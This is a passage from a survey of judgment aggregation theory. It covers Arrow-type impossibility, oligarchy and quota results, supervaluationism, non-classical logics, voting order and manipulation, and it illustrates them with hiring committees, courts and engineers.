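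This is Arrow's theorem for strict rankings of three options. On this agenda, independence means the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and unanimity means the group ranks one option above another if every member does. With more than three options, every three form a block like this one, and the blocks overlap, so chains connect the whole agenda. Dietrich and List take the derivation as evidence that judgment aggregation is the more general subject.

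Arrow's own theorem also allows members to be indifferent between options, which the derivation above does not cover. Mongin notes two ways to extend it, but considers both roundabout and suspects that they will disappoint people who already have a direct proof. The method is more useful for new problems. In the group identification problem of Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein, people vote on which of them belong to some social group, given that at least one does and at least one does not. With three people, the infeasible strings are 000 and 111, the same as for a, b and c. This problem therefore has the same structure as ranking three candidates, and the same proof shows that only dictatorships are possible.

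Asking different questions can remove the difficulty. Nehring and Puppe describe a ranking by its bottom sets. A bottom set consists of some option and everything ranked no higher than it, so the ranking xyz has the bottom sets {z}, {y, z} and {x, y, z}. The group votes on whether each set of options is a bottom set. Two sets can both be bottom sets only if one contains the other, and any collection of sets nested in this way describes a ranking, possibly with ties. Every inconsistent set of answers therefore contains two that conflict with each other, so majority voting is consistent.

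In Condorcet's example, the voters rank the candidates xyz, yzx and zxy. The only bottom set that any two of them share is the set of all three candidates, so the majority accepts only that set and the result is a three-way tie. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to judge whether this solves Arrow's problem. It does not meet Arrow's conditions, because the group's choice between x and y now depends on where the members place z. But it shows that the impossibility depends on both the set of opinions and the list of questions asked about them.

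### Agendas with premises and conclusions

In the court and committee examples, the answers to some questions, the premises, fix the answers to the rest. According to List and Puppe, every rule for such an agenda that is independent and monotonic and respects unanimity is an oligarchy. Under an oligarchy, the group accepts whatever all members of a fixed subgroup accept, and adopts a fixed default answer on any question that divides them. If the subgroup has one member, the rule is a dictatorship. If the agenda splits into unrelated parts, each part can have a different oligarchy.

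The hiring committee's default must be to reject everything. Dokow and Holzman found that on this agenda the result holds even without monotonicity. They also found that no agenda of two free premises and one conclusion that depends on them forces a dictatorship. They suggest this is why List and Pettit needed stronger conditions than Arrow's to turn the paradox into an impossibility theorem.

An oligarchy avoids contradictions, but it can adopt positions that most of its members reject. In List and Puppe's example, a cabinet of three votes on p, "current emissions lead to global warming", on p → q, "if they do, we should reduce emissions", and on q, "we should reduce emissions". They show that the default ¬p, p → q, q is consistent for this agenda. Suppose all three ministers are oligarchs. The first accepts all three propositions, the second accepts only p, and the third accepts only p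 → q. They disagree on every proposition, so the cabinet adopts the default. It decides to reduce emissions, which two of the three ministers oppose, and denies that emissions cause warming, which two of the three believe.

Adding the legal doctrine to a court's agenda further restricts the possible voting rules. Mongin compares two versions of the contract case. If the judges take the doctrine for granted and vote only on the contract, the breach and the damages, the agenda has the same structure as the hiring committee's, and oligarchies are possible. If they also vote on the doctrine d ↔ (v ∧ b), the agenda becomes totally blocked. For example, together with ¬d, ¬v now entails the doctrine, because a court that finds no contract and awards no damages has acted as the doctrine requires. The agenda also has the even-number-negation property, so only dictatorships remain. List and Pettit's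 decision to treat the law as one more proposition therefore removes the last rules under which the judges could have shared power.

The meaning of "if" also matters. In standard propositional logic, p → q is true whenever p is false, so nobody can consistently reject both p and p → q. In ordinary speech, a minister can consistently deny both that emissions cause warming and that warming would be a reason to cut them. List and Puppe report that under a reading closer to ordinary speech, the cabinet can reasonably decide q by majority and require at least three quarters of the votes to accept p, and the same for p → q. If both pass, at least half the members accept both and therefore accept q, and in a group of odd size at least half means a majority. This rule has no oligarchs, and every member has the same influence.

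### Stronger independence and no unanimity

Even when majority voting is consistent, the wording of the agenda can determine the result. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, considers a cabinet with three equal camps. The first thinks the country can afford a deficit and education spending should rise. The second accepts only the claim about the deficit, and the third accepts neither. If the cabinet votes on the two claims, it accepts the one about the deficit and rejects the one about education. If the chair replaces the education claim with "education spending should rise if and only if we can afford a deficit", the first and third camps accept the new claim, so it passes. Together, the accepted claims now imply that spending should rise. Both agendas settle the same matters, and neither can produce a contradiction.

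Independence does not prevent this, because it applies only to propositions on the agenda. Dietrich proposes a condition that does. It requires that whether the group adopts a complete judgment set depend only on which members hold that set. He proves that when an agenda has at least two propositions that are not trivially related, only dictatorships and rules that always give the same result satisfy this condition.

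Dietrich's condition is so demanding that majority voting violates it even on two unconnected questions. If three members submit 11, 10 and 01, the majority is 11. If the second and third members both switch to 00, the majority is 00. In both cases only the first member holds 11, so the condition requires the group to adopt 11 both times or neither time. That seems too strict, since the other two members have changed their minds about the questions being decided.

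Other work drops the unanimity requirement. Independence alone then excludes little, because a group that ignores its members and always announces the same consistent opinion satisfies it. Dietrich and List show that systematicity leaves only dictatorships and inverse dictatorships if the agenda has the even-number-negation property and a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. Inverse dictatorships are consistent only on some agendas. They work for rankings, since reversing every judgment in a ranking gives another ranking, but not for the hiring committee. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's classification to independent rules that need not respect unanimity, including rules for questions with more than two possible answers.

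### Judgments about what is necessary

All the agendas so far contain plain statements of fact or value. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) ask whether the difficulty disappears if members judge only what must or may be the case. In modal logic, □p means "necessarily p" and ◇p means "possibly p". A model consists of possible worlds, with arrows from each world to the worlds accessible from it. □p is true at a world if p is true at every world reached by following one arrow from it, and □□p is true there if p is true at every world reached by following two arrows.

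One of their structures is a ring of worlds with a starting point outside it. In the smallest case, the ring has worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with an arrow to the next, and the starting point has arrows to 0 and 1. Seen from the starting point, □p means that p is true at 0 and 1, □□p that it is true at 1 and 2, □□□p at 2 and 3, and □□□□p at 3 and 0. After that the pattern repeats. Three members with different views about where p is true can vote like this:

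| | □p | □□p | □□□p | □□□□p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (p is true at every world) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 (only at 0 and 1) | yes | no | no | no |
| Member 3 (only at 2 and 3) | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | no |

The majority accepts □p and □□□p, which together imply that p is true at all four worlds. The other two statements must then be true, but the majority rejects them. The overlap between neighbouring pairs of worlds connects the statements, as shared propositions do in the hiring committee example.

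Nagai and Ono prove that on this ring, and on many larger ones, every rule that satisfies unanimity and "positive-negative neutrality" is a dictatorship. They prove the same for another family of rings, with an agenda that alternates □ and ◇. Positive-negative neutrality requires that if exactly the same people accept r in one profile and ¬r in another, the group accepts r in the first profile if and only if it accepts ¬r in the second. This condition implies independence.

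Dokow and Holzman's theorem already applied to modal agendas, since it covers any logic in which propositions are either true or false. Nagai and Ono show that the arrangement of worlds alone can link propositions, even if every statement on the agenda is about the same p. They therefore state their condition in terms of that arrangement. The condition requires chains only between propositions without a negation, and it includes a form of even-number negation in every link.

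These chains are weaker than total blockedness, so the dictatorship result holds only with the stronger neutrality condition. Suppose the group accepts each statement on the ring only if every member does. The result is always consistent, because it describes the case in which p is true at exactly the worlds where all members think it is. This veto rule therefore satisfies independence and unanimity, as it does in the hiring committee, and has no dictator. The agenda also depends on an unusual notion of necessity. In many standard modal logics, "necessarily necessarily p" is equivalent to "necessarily p", so the four questions in the table would reduce to one.

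## Asking less of the group or of its members, 2003 to 2026

The dictatorship theorem needs all of its assumptions, so a group can escape it by giving one up. Many authors would drop independence, for instance by letting the group vote on the premises first. The other assumptions concern what the group must produce and what its members may believe. A group might leave some questions open or accept some inconsistency, or its members' opinions might never form the patterns that cause trouble.

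### Leaving some questions open

Under a quota rule, the group accepts a proposition if at least a fixed number of members accept it. A proposition and its negation have separate quotas, so the group may accept neither. Dietrich and List (2007) show in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that these are the only rules that satisfy universal domain, anonymity, independence and monotonicity without settling any proposition in advance.

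A quota guarantees consistent group judgments if it requires every accepted proposition to receive more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda.

1. If the group contradicted itself, it would accept all the propositions in some minimally inconsistent set. There are at most k of them.
2. More than (k − 1)/k of the members accept each of these propositions, so fewer than n/k reject it.
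3. Together the propositions therefore receive fewer than k × n/k = n rejections.
4. But every member is consistent and has to reject at least one of them, which makes at least n rejections. So the group cannot contradict itself.

On the hiring committee's agenda k is 3, so the quota must exceed two thirds. In a committee of ten, that means seven votes.

| Number of members | p (teaches well) | q (does good research) | p ∧ q | ¬(p ∧ q) |
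|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| **Votes** | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| **Accepted?** | yes | yes | no | no |

With a quota of seven, the committee accepts that the candidate teaches well and that the candidate does good research, but takes no view on whether the candidate does both, so its judgments are consistent but not deductively closed. Under simple majority rule, it would also have accepted that the candidate does not do both, which contradicts the other two judgments.

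List and Pettit had found a bound of this form in 2002, with k as the number of questions on the agenda. List and Puppe point out that the newer value of k makes the bound exact. Ranking five candidates involves ten pairwise comparisons, so the old bound requires more than 90% of the votes. More than 80% is enough, because the largest minimally inconsistent set is a cycle through all five candidates, which has five comparisons.

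Quotas can also differ between propositions. Dietrich and List prove that a quota rule is consistent exactly when, for every minimally inconsistent set of j propositions, the quotas add up to more than n(j − 1). The committee of ten could therefore accept each of p, q, p ∧ q, ¬p and ¬q with only six votes, provided it required nine for ¬(p ∧ q). The quotas for p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) would then add up to 21, which exceeds n(j − 1) = 20. This committee would decide on teaching and research by ordinary majority, but would seldom declare that a candidate does not do both.

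A uniform quota of seven can produce stalemate, because any four members can block any proposition. List thinks such a rule might suit bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, but it is a poor solution for a court, which must reach a verdict. He adds that completeness is almost a requirement when the agenda consists of the questions a group has to decide.

### Drawing every conclusion

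A group might want to leave questions open and still accept whatever follows from its judgments. On the committee's agenda, a uniform quota guarantees this only if it requires unanimity. Suppose the committee of ten sets its quota at nine. One member doubts only the candidate's teaching, another doubts only the research, and the other eight doubt neither. Then p and q each get nine votes and p ∧ q gets eight, so the committee again accepts two propositions without their conjunction.

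The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors called completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption" in 2006 and studied what happens without it. He considered independent rules that respect unanimity and always give consistent, deductively closed results. He proved that on a very rich, infinite agenda, every such rule has a fixed subgroup of oligarchs, and the group accepts at least everything on which they all agree. Dietrich and List and, independently, Dokow and Holzman then sharpened this result and extended it to finite agendas. If an agenda is totally blocked and has the even-number-negation property, the group accepts exactly what all the oligarchs accept and leaves every other question open, unlike the oligarchies with defaults described earlier, which always give an answer.

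The agenda p, q, p ∧ q, p ∨ q has both properties and illustrates the proof. Chains of entailment still ensure that the same coalitions win for every proposition, as in the dictatorship proof. In the short proof of Pauly and van Hees's theorem, p ∧ q was enough to show that the overlap of two winning coalitions also wins, and that a winning coalition still wins when new members join. Both steps require only closure, so they hold here too.

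The members shared by all winning coalitions form the smallest winning coalition, M. M has at least one member, because otherwise the group would accept propositions that everybody rejects. The group therefore accepts a proposition exactly when everyone in M does. Completeness would require either a coalition or its complement to win, which would reduce M to one person. Without completeness, both can lose, so M can be any size.

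If the rule also treats members equally, M has to include the whole group, which leaves only the unanimity rule. In a group of 100, a single dissenter on each proposition is then enough to leave the entire agenda undecided.

The original hiring committee has slightly more freedom, because its agenda is not totally blocked. Its veto rule satisfies independence and closure, yet produces an answer to every question, since one vote is enough to accept a negation. Dietrich and List need systematicity to show that only oligarchies are possible for that agenda. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard had discovered a similar oligarchy theorem for rankings decades earlier, but did not publish it until 2014.

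### Truth on every reading

In November 2026, List and colleagues applied the oligarchy theorem to vague and ambiguous language. One of their examples is a nineteenth-century New York lawsuit in which a fish oil inspector demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The defendant objected that whales are not fish. "Whale oil is fish oil" was true in the everyday sense of "fish" and false in the scientific sense.

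According to supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every admissible reading, and neither otherwise. If both readings of "fish" are admissible, "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false. In the language of judgment aggregation, the readings are the members of a group and the supervaluationist uses the unanimity rule.

List and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets five conditions. They assume that the language is not trivially small and contains the negation of each of its sentences and the conjunction of any two.

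| Condition | What it requires | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent readings. | Majority voting, for some restricted combinations |
| Consequence-closed truth | Whatever follows from true sentences is true. | Supermajority rules, if truth must still be consistent |
| Global unanimity preservation | If all readings agree about every sentence, they settle what is true. | Little of interest, mainly rules that fix the truth in advance, and these also violate sensitivity |
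| Sentence-wise independence | The status of a sentence depends only on what the readings imply about that sentence. | Many rules, including ones that work out compound sentences from their parts |
| Sensitivity | Every reading can make a difference to the result in some situation. | Oligarchies, in which only some readings count |

The first four conditions lead to an oligarchy, and sensitivity then makes every reading an oligarch. Equal treatment of the readings therefore follows without being assumed.

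Small changes to the conditions lead to rival theories. Replacing the second condition with its mirror image, which concerns what follows from rejecting sentences, leaves subvaluationism as the only possible rule. Under subvaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on at least one reading, so whale oil both is and is not fish oil. If every sentence must be either true or false and never both, no rule meets all five conditions. If sensitivity is then dropped, a single reading decides which sentences are true. List and colleagues connect this result with the epistemic theory of vagueness, defended by the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, which holds that there is a correct cut-off between heaps and non-heaps even if nobody can know where it is.

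The characterisation of supervaluationism also holds for infinitely many readings. A rule that counts a sentence as true if it fails on only finitely many readings meets the first four conditions, but it fails sensitivity because changing a single reading never changes the result. The characterisation of dictatorship does not hold for infinite groups, because they allow the ultrafilter rules that have no dictator.

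The theorem's support for supervaluationism depends on independence, which critics of supervaluationism have reason to reject. Supervaluationism makes "the king is bald or not bald" true even if the king is a borderline case and neither half is true. Strong Kleene logic avoids this by calculating the status of a compound sentence from the status of its parts, so the sentence about the king is neither true nor false. This violates independence, because the status of a compound sentence then depends on more than what the readings imply about that sentence. Anyone who thinks compound sentences get their truth from their parts will therefore see the theorem as an argument against independence.

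The supermajority option can require a quota close to unanimity. In a language with all negations and conjunctions, k equals the number of situations that the language can distinguish, because the denials of all these situations together form a minimally inconsistent set. Two unrelated simple sentences distinguish four situations, so the quota must exceed three quarters. Ten such sentences distinguish 1,024 situations, so the quota must exceed 99.9%.

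### Tolerating some inconsistency

Oligarchies and high enough quotas both keep a group's judgments consistent. Briggs, Cariani, Easwaran and Fitelson (2014), in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, argue that consistency is too strict a requirement even for individuals. They start from the preface paradox. A writer has good evidence for each claim in a long book, but knows that long books contain mistakes and admits in the preface that this one probably does too. The writer's beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

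Briggs and colleagues therefore replace consistency with a standard based on accuracy. A judgment set is incoherent if some rival set makes no more mistakes in any possible case and fewer in at least one. Otherwise it is coherent. The hiring committee's majority judgments, p, q and ¬(p ∧ q), pass this test. Here are the mistakes that they and the three members' judgments would contain in each case:

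| Judgments | Candidate does both well | Only teaches well | Only does good research | Does neither well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: p, q, ¬(p ∧ q) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1: p, q, p ∧ q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Member 2: p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 3: ¬p, q, ¬(p ∧ q) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The majority's set is certain to contain an error, but each member's set, and each of the other four possible sets, does worse than the majority's in at least one case.

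Majority voting by an odd number of consistent members is always coherent in this sense. Suppose some rival set of opinions did at least as well as the majority's in every possible case. On the questions where the two sets differ, one is right whenever the other is wrong, so the majority would have to be wrong on at least half of these questions in every case. Each member's opinions describe a possible case, so each member would disagree with the majority on at least half of them. But fewer than half of the members disagree with the majority on any one question, so the average member disagrees with it on fewer than half of these questions, and no such rival set can exist.

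This argument assumes that the members are consistent. If individuals need not be consistent, because of the preface paradox, it is natural to ask only that the members, like the group, be coherent. Briggs and colleagues show that more complex versions of the old problem then return. Suppose six applicants compete for at most three grants and a panel of three predicts the results. The first panellist thinks that A and B have no chance and that three of the other four will win, with no idea which one will miss out. The panellist therefore gives each of those four a 75% chance and predicts that each will win. Predicting four winners is inconsistent but coherent, because changing any of the answers would increase the expected number of mistakes.

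The second panellist reasons in the same way but rules out C and D, and the third rules out E and F. Every applicant has two votes out of three, so the panel predicts six winners. At least three of these predictions must be wrong. Predicting no winners would never be less accurate, and would be more accurate if the funder awarded fewer than three grants. This makes the panel incoherent, even though each of its members is coherent.

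A broader objection is that groups need more from their judgments than accuracy. List observes that inconsistent judgments give no guidance when a group has to act, and Pettit argued for consistency on the grounds that a group should answer to its own reasons. A court that finds a valid contract and a breach but awards no damages may be coherent, yet it cannot explain its verdict to the plaintiff. The comparison with the preface paradox is also strained, because the author's contradiction is spread over hundreds of claims and nobody can say which is wrong, while the court's involves only three or four propositions. The weaker standard seems better suited to a panel of forecasters than to judges.

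### Changing the logic

Another way to keep majority voting is to change what counts as a contradiction. Porello (2017), in *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, tests several alternatives to classical logic. Under intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every proposition is either true or false, the committee still contradicts itself because p and q still entail p ∧ q.

Linear logic is more promising. Classical logic lets an argument include unused premises and use the same premise more than once. Linear logic forbids both, so it can treat premises as resources that people use up. In Porello's example, someone with one euro can buy a coffee, but should not conclude that they will have both the coffee and the euro.

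Without those two freedoms, "and" splits into two connectives. The multiplicative "and" combines separate premises, so "p and q" follows from p and q taken together. The additive "and" follows only from premises that are enough to derive p and, used again from the start, also enough to derive q. The premises p and q do not meet this condition, because deriving p would leave q unused. If the committee uses the additive "and", it can therefore accept p, accept q and deny "p and q" without contradicting itself.

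Porello proves that this holds in general. If an agenda uses only additive connectives, every valid inference has one premise and one conclusion, so minimally inconsistent sets contain at most two propositions. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so majority voting is consistent on every such agenda. The same is true of the additive part of relevant logic, which requires premises to be relevant to their conclusions. The contradiction returns if the committee uses the multiplicative "and", or if the logic again allows premises that an inference doesn't use.

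Porello suggests holding members to classical logic and the group to additive logic. This preserves majority voting in full but prevents the group from doing most of what it would want to do with its judgments. The committee's answers are the same as before, but it can no longer combine any two of them to reach a third. A firm that has accepted three reasons for buying a guard could not infer from them that it should buy one. Its answers no longer count as contradictory, but the proposal does not settle what the firm should do. Porello leaves a detailed analysis of discursive dilemmas to later work.

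### Members who line up

The remaining option is to drop universal domain. A rule has to handle problematic profiles only if they occur, and in 2003 List described a type of profile for which majority voting always gives consistent judgments. A profile is unidimensionally aligned if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The line might run from the political left to the right, or from cautious to bold. The members' order must be the same for every proposition, but the supporters can be on the left for some propositions and on the right for others.

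List gives an example with five members of a government:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: we can afford a budget deficit | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| p → q: if we can, we should spend more on health care | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| q: we should spend more on health care | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers match those of member 3, who stands in the middle. In any aligned group of odd size, the supporters of a proposition form a block that starts at one end of the line, and this block includes the median member exactly when it is a majority. The group therefore accepts exactly what the median member accepts, and is as consistent as that member. With an even number of members, the group accepts exactly the propositions that both middle members accept, so its judgments are consistent but may be incomplete.

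The original hiring committee cannot line up in this way. Only member 3 rejects p, only member 2 rejects q, and only member 1 accepts p ∧ q, so each of the three would need one of the line's two ends.

Alignment is sufficient but not necessary for consistency. A weaker condition, value restriction, requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no member accepts together. Any two majorities share at least one member, so the two propositions cannot both win a majority. The committee would satisfy this condition if nobody thought that the candidate both teaches well and does good research. List and Puppe also describe a local form of alignment, in which members may be ordered differently for each minimally inconsistent set.

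The likelihood of alignment depends on the agenda as well as the members. List and colleagues suggest that readings of a single vague word might line up by their cut-off points. Suppose that a heap starts at 5 grains on one reading, at 15 on another and at 25 on a third. The readings are aligned on "20 grains make a heap", which is true on the first two, and "10 grains make a heap", which is true only on the first. The majority accepts the first sentence and rejects the second. But if the agenda also includes "20 grains make a heap and 10 do not", which is true only on the middle reading, the majority rejects it and contradicts itself. Their theorem assumes a language with all such conjunctions, so any three different readings will break the alignment. Alignment can therefore keep majority voting about heaps consistent only if the agenda leaves out these compound sentences.

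Some political theorists hope that discussion can make members' opinions cohesive enough for majority voting. List cites David Miller, Jack Knight and James Johnson, and his own work with John Dryzek, for this suggestion. Members can still disagree, as the five in the table do on every proposition, provided they disagree along the same dimension. Discussion may help them discover that dimension, but it could also raise a consideration nobody had thought of and divide the group along a different one.

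Some evidence supports the hopeful view. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) compared people's rankings of policies before and after organised discussions called Deliberative Polls. After the discussions, the rankings were closer to single-peaked, a related condition in which the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The change was larger on less prominent issues and was not just a by-product of greater agreement. However, the study measured preferences between policies, not judgments on logically connected propositions.

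In *Group Communication and the Transformation of Judgments* (2011), List modelled discussion as a process that turns members' initial opinions into their opinions afterwards. He proved that, under some initially plausible conditions, nobody ever changes their mind if the members revise their views one proposition at a time. On this account, a committee that wants discussion to help should discuss teaching, research and the connection between them together, even if it votes on them separately.

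## Voting on the premises first, 2004 to 2011

A group that wants an answer to every question, whatever consistent opinions its members hold, must usually give up independence or accept an oligarchy or a dictator. The natural choice is to give up independence for the conclusion. A hiring committee can vote separately on a candidate's teaching and research, and then use the two results, instead of a third vote, to decide whether the candidate does both well.

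### The premise-based procedure

Under the premise-based procedure, a group picks some propositions p₁, …, pₖ on its agenda X as premises. They have to meet two requirements:

- The premises are logically independent, so all 2ᵏ combinations of answers to them are possible.
- Each combination of answers settles every other proposition on the agenda.

The group takes a majority vote on each premise. Let M be the resulting set of answers, which contains pⱼ if more than half of the members accept pⱼ, and ¬pⱼ otherwise. The group then accepts everything that follows from M:

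F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {r ∈ X : M entails r}.

The result is always consistent. Because the premises are independent, there is a possible case in which every answer in M is true, and everything that follows from M is true in that case too. The result is also complete, because M entails either r or ¬r for every r on the agenda. If the committee treated p ∧ q as a third premise, the premises would no longer be independent and the old contradiction could return. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so a group could require more votes for some premises than for others.

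In the hiring committee, M is {p, q}, so the committee accepts p ∧ q, which only member 1 believes. If members 2 and 3 had instead thought the candidate did neither thing well, member 1 would still be the only supporter of p ∧ q, but the committee would reject it. The procedure therefore violates independence, though only for the conclusion. List and Puppe report that Dietrich characterised the procedure by weakening independence in this way.

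Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes only on p ∧ q and takes no view on p or q. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List connect the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures with two ideas of democracy. Deliberative democrats want groups to base their decisions on reasons they have agreed on collectively. On a "minimal liberal" view, people need to agree only on what to do, and can keep their reasons private.

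### Taking the questions in a fixed order

The premise-based procedure needs an agenda that divides into premises and conclusions. The sequential priority procedure, which List studied in detail in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002), is more general. The group takes the propositions on any agenda in a fixed order. If its earlier decisions entail an answer to the next question, it adopts that answer, and otherwise it votes. The group can never contradict itself, because it never accepts anything its earlier decisions rule out. If the premises come first, this is the premise-based procedure.

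The hiring committee can take its three questions in six orders. The votes are the same as before, with majorities for p, for q and against p ∧ q.

| Question taken last | The committee votes for | It then has to accept | Whose opinion is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | p and q | p ∧ q | Member 1's |
| q | p and ¬(p ∧ q) | ¬q | Member 2's |
| p | q and ¬(p ∧ q) | ¬p | Member 3's |

Each row covers two orders, since swapping the first two questions makes no difference. The committee always overrules its majority on the last question. A member who chairs the meeting can therefore make the committee adopt that member's entire opinion just by choosing the order.

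List proved that the order can reverse a group's answer exactly when the results of voting on each proposition separately are inconsistent. The reasoning is short for majority voting in a group of odd size:

1. If the majority's answers are consistent, no earlier decision ever conflicts with a later majority. Every order then produces the majority's answers.
2. If they are inconsistent, some minimally inconsistent set consists entirely of propositions with majority support. Choose any proposition r in it. If r comes first, it passes. If the others come first, they all pass, because they are consistent with each other, and together they entail ¬r.

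Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the problem. List used his and Pettit's theorem to show that the order of voting will still matter for some combinations of opinions if the group always reaches an answer, uses the same rule for every proposition, and treats its members alike.

The order of votes also matters in List's version of Pettit's budget example, about a government with three ministers. The first wants to spend more on education and health care, the second on education and defence, and the third on health care and defence. None of them wants to raise taxes. The government can afford any two of the increases without raising taxes, but not all three. If the ministers vote on spending first, each increase passes by two votes to one, and they have to raise taxes. If they first rule out a tax rise and then approve more money for education and health care, they have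 to reject the increase for defence, although two of the three support it. A chair who wants more money for defence would therefore put the tax vote last.

List distinguishes the order in which a group decides propositions from their logical priority, meaning that some are more fundamental than others. He thinks letting earlier decisions bind later ones is most plausible if the order reflects logical priority, if the law requires it (as with precedent), or if reversing a decision would be costly or damage the group's credibility.

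One person can face the same problem. List imagines someone who finds it plausible that young people should be free to choose what to do after school, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. They also find it plausible that national service reduces youth crime, and that this would justify it. They will accept the conclusion of whichever argument they consider first. Gold and List (2004) used the model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same problem is presented differently.

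### Which propositions are the premises?

An agenda can have more than one possible set of premises, so the premise-based procedure may not avoid arbitrary orders, even though it puts the premises before the conclusion. In the contract case, the judges vote on v (there was a valid contract), b (there was a breach), d (the defendant owes damages) and the doctrine d ↔ (v ∧ b). Two sets of premises meet both requirements. One consists of v, b and the doctrine, and the other of v, b and d. Majorities accept v and b but reject d, and all three judges accept the doctrine.

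| Premises | What the court concludes about the remaining proposition |
|---|---|
| v, b, doctrine | The defendant owes damages. |
| v, b, d | The doctrine is false. |

Logic alone doesn't favour either choice, but in court the law does, because judges are supposed to decide on damages by applying the doctrine. It is harder to tell premises from conclusions in the government's budget, since neither the spending plans nor the tax decision is obviously the reason for the other.

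In the last row of the table, the court even rejects a doctrine that all its judges accept. The ministers likewise had to raise taxes, which they all opposed, when they voted on spending first.

### Overruling a unanimous group

Suppose three engineers are investigating a leak at a chemical plant that has three safety valves. Each thinks that a different valve failed.

| | Did valve A fail? | Did valve B fail? | Did valve C fail? | Did at least one valve fail? |
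|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Engineer 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Engineer 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

The conclusion is "A failed or B failed or C failed". If the engineers vote on the premises, they conclude that all three valves worked, although each of them is convinced that a valve failed.

This can't happen with only two premises in a group of odd size. If all n members accept "A or B", each accepts at least one of the two premises, so the premises together receive at least n votes and one must have a majority. With three premises, the votes can be divided so that none has a majority. The engineers could avoid the problem by recording a failure whenever at least a third of them report it. If everyone reports at least one failure, some valve must reach that quota. When "and" joins three premises, the group can similarly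 avoid the problem by accepting each premise only if more than two thirds of the members do.

No quota works when the question is whether *exactly* one valve failed. All three engineers think so, but majority voting gives no failures and the one-third quota gives three. To respect their agreement, the group needs a rule that returns 100, 010 or 001 whenever every engineer submits one of those strings. This agenda is totally blocked, because one valve's failure rules out failures of the others, and if two valves worked, the third must have failed. It also has the even-number-negation property. By Dokow and Holzman's theorem, one engineer must decide everything if the group settles each valve separately and adopts any full set of answers that all the engineers share.

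In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), Nehring proved a general result of this kind for groups that vote on several criteria and derive a decision from them by an agreed rule. Unless that rule is particularly simple or the group has a dictator, the group will sometimes overrule its members' unanimous view of the decision. As List and Puppe explain, the theorem assumes that the votes on the criteria satisfy independence and monotonicity.

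Mongin's theorem, from the same year, requires independence only for simple propositions, so the group can work out its views on compound ones. It also requires the group to accept any proposition that all its members accept. On sufficiently rich agendas, only dictatorships meet these conditions. Mongin wanted to show that the impossibility survives when independence is weakened, while Nehring was more interested in the unanimous decision itself, which he treated as a matter of the members' welfare. His "Pareto principle" is the economists' principle that a group should choose what all its members prefer.

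Defenders of the premise-based procedure can reply, as Pettit argues, that a group owes people reasons for its decisions. Kornhauser and Sager doubt that a group can fully meet this ideal. They argue that in paradoxical cases a group can hold a rational set of views about its reasons by voting on them, or about its outcomes by voting on those, but not both.

Another reply is that agreement may count for little if people have different reasons for it. Mongin (2017) calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that it has no normative standing. He is discussing preferences and the Pareto principle, but the idea also applies to the engineers, each of whom rejects the other two's diagnoses. Even so, it would be reckless to restart the plant on the grounds that no valve had failed. The engineers' disagreement about which valve failed weakens the evidence against each one, but it doesn't show that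 all three are safe. The reply works better for a court that has to justify its verdict than for engineers who have to prevent another leak.

### Misreporting a premise

Premise-based voting can also reward dishonesty, as Moen's argument about the firm showed. Member 3 of the hiring committee thinks the candidate does good research but teaches badly, and so rejects p ∧ q. If everyone votes honestly, the committee accepts p ∧ q. If member 3 falsely votes against q, only member 1 supports it, so the committee rejects q and therefore p ∧ q. Member 2 can get the same result by falsely voting against p. Neither would gain by lying if the committee voted only on p ∧ q.

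Dietrich and List distinguish between an opportunity to manipulate the result and an incentive to do so. A member has an opportunity if the group's answer on some proposition differs from the member's own, and the member could change the group's answer by submitting a different judgment set. This depends only on the rule, whereas an incentive also depends on what the member wants. Member 3's lie corrects what member 3 sees as a mistake about p ∧ q, but it introduces one about q. Member 3 would therefore lie if they cared only about whether the committee hires the candidate, but not if they cared only about the committee's stated reasons.

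A rule is non-manipulable if it never gives anyone such an opportunity. Among rules with universal domain, the non-manipulable ones are exactly those that are independent and monotonic. Dietrich and List's proof has three parts.

1. Suppose the rule is independent and monotonic, and a member disagrees with the group about r. If the member lies only about other propositions, independence keeps the group's answer on r the same. If the member lies about r, this only adds support for the group's answer, so by monotonicity it still stands.
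2. Suppose the rule is not monotonic. Then in some profile the group accepts r, one member rejects it, and the group would reject r if that member switched to accepting it. The member can get r rejected by pretending to accept it.
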